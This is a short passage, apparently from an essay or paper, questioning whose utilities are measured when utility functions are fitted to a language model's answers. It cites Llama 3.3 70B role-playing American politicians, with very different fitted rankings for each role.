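It is also unclear whose utilities these are. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer the same kind of question in the role of various American politicians, and fitted utilities to each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The same model can therefore produce very different rankings depending on its instructions. The utilities fitted to its ordinary answers may belong to the assistant its developers trained it to play, and may not predict what it would choose in another role.
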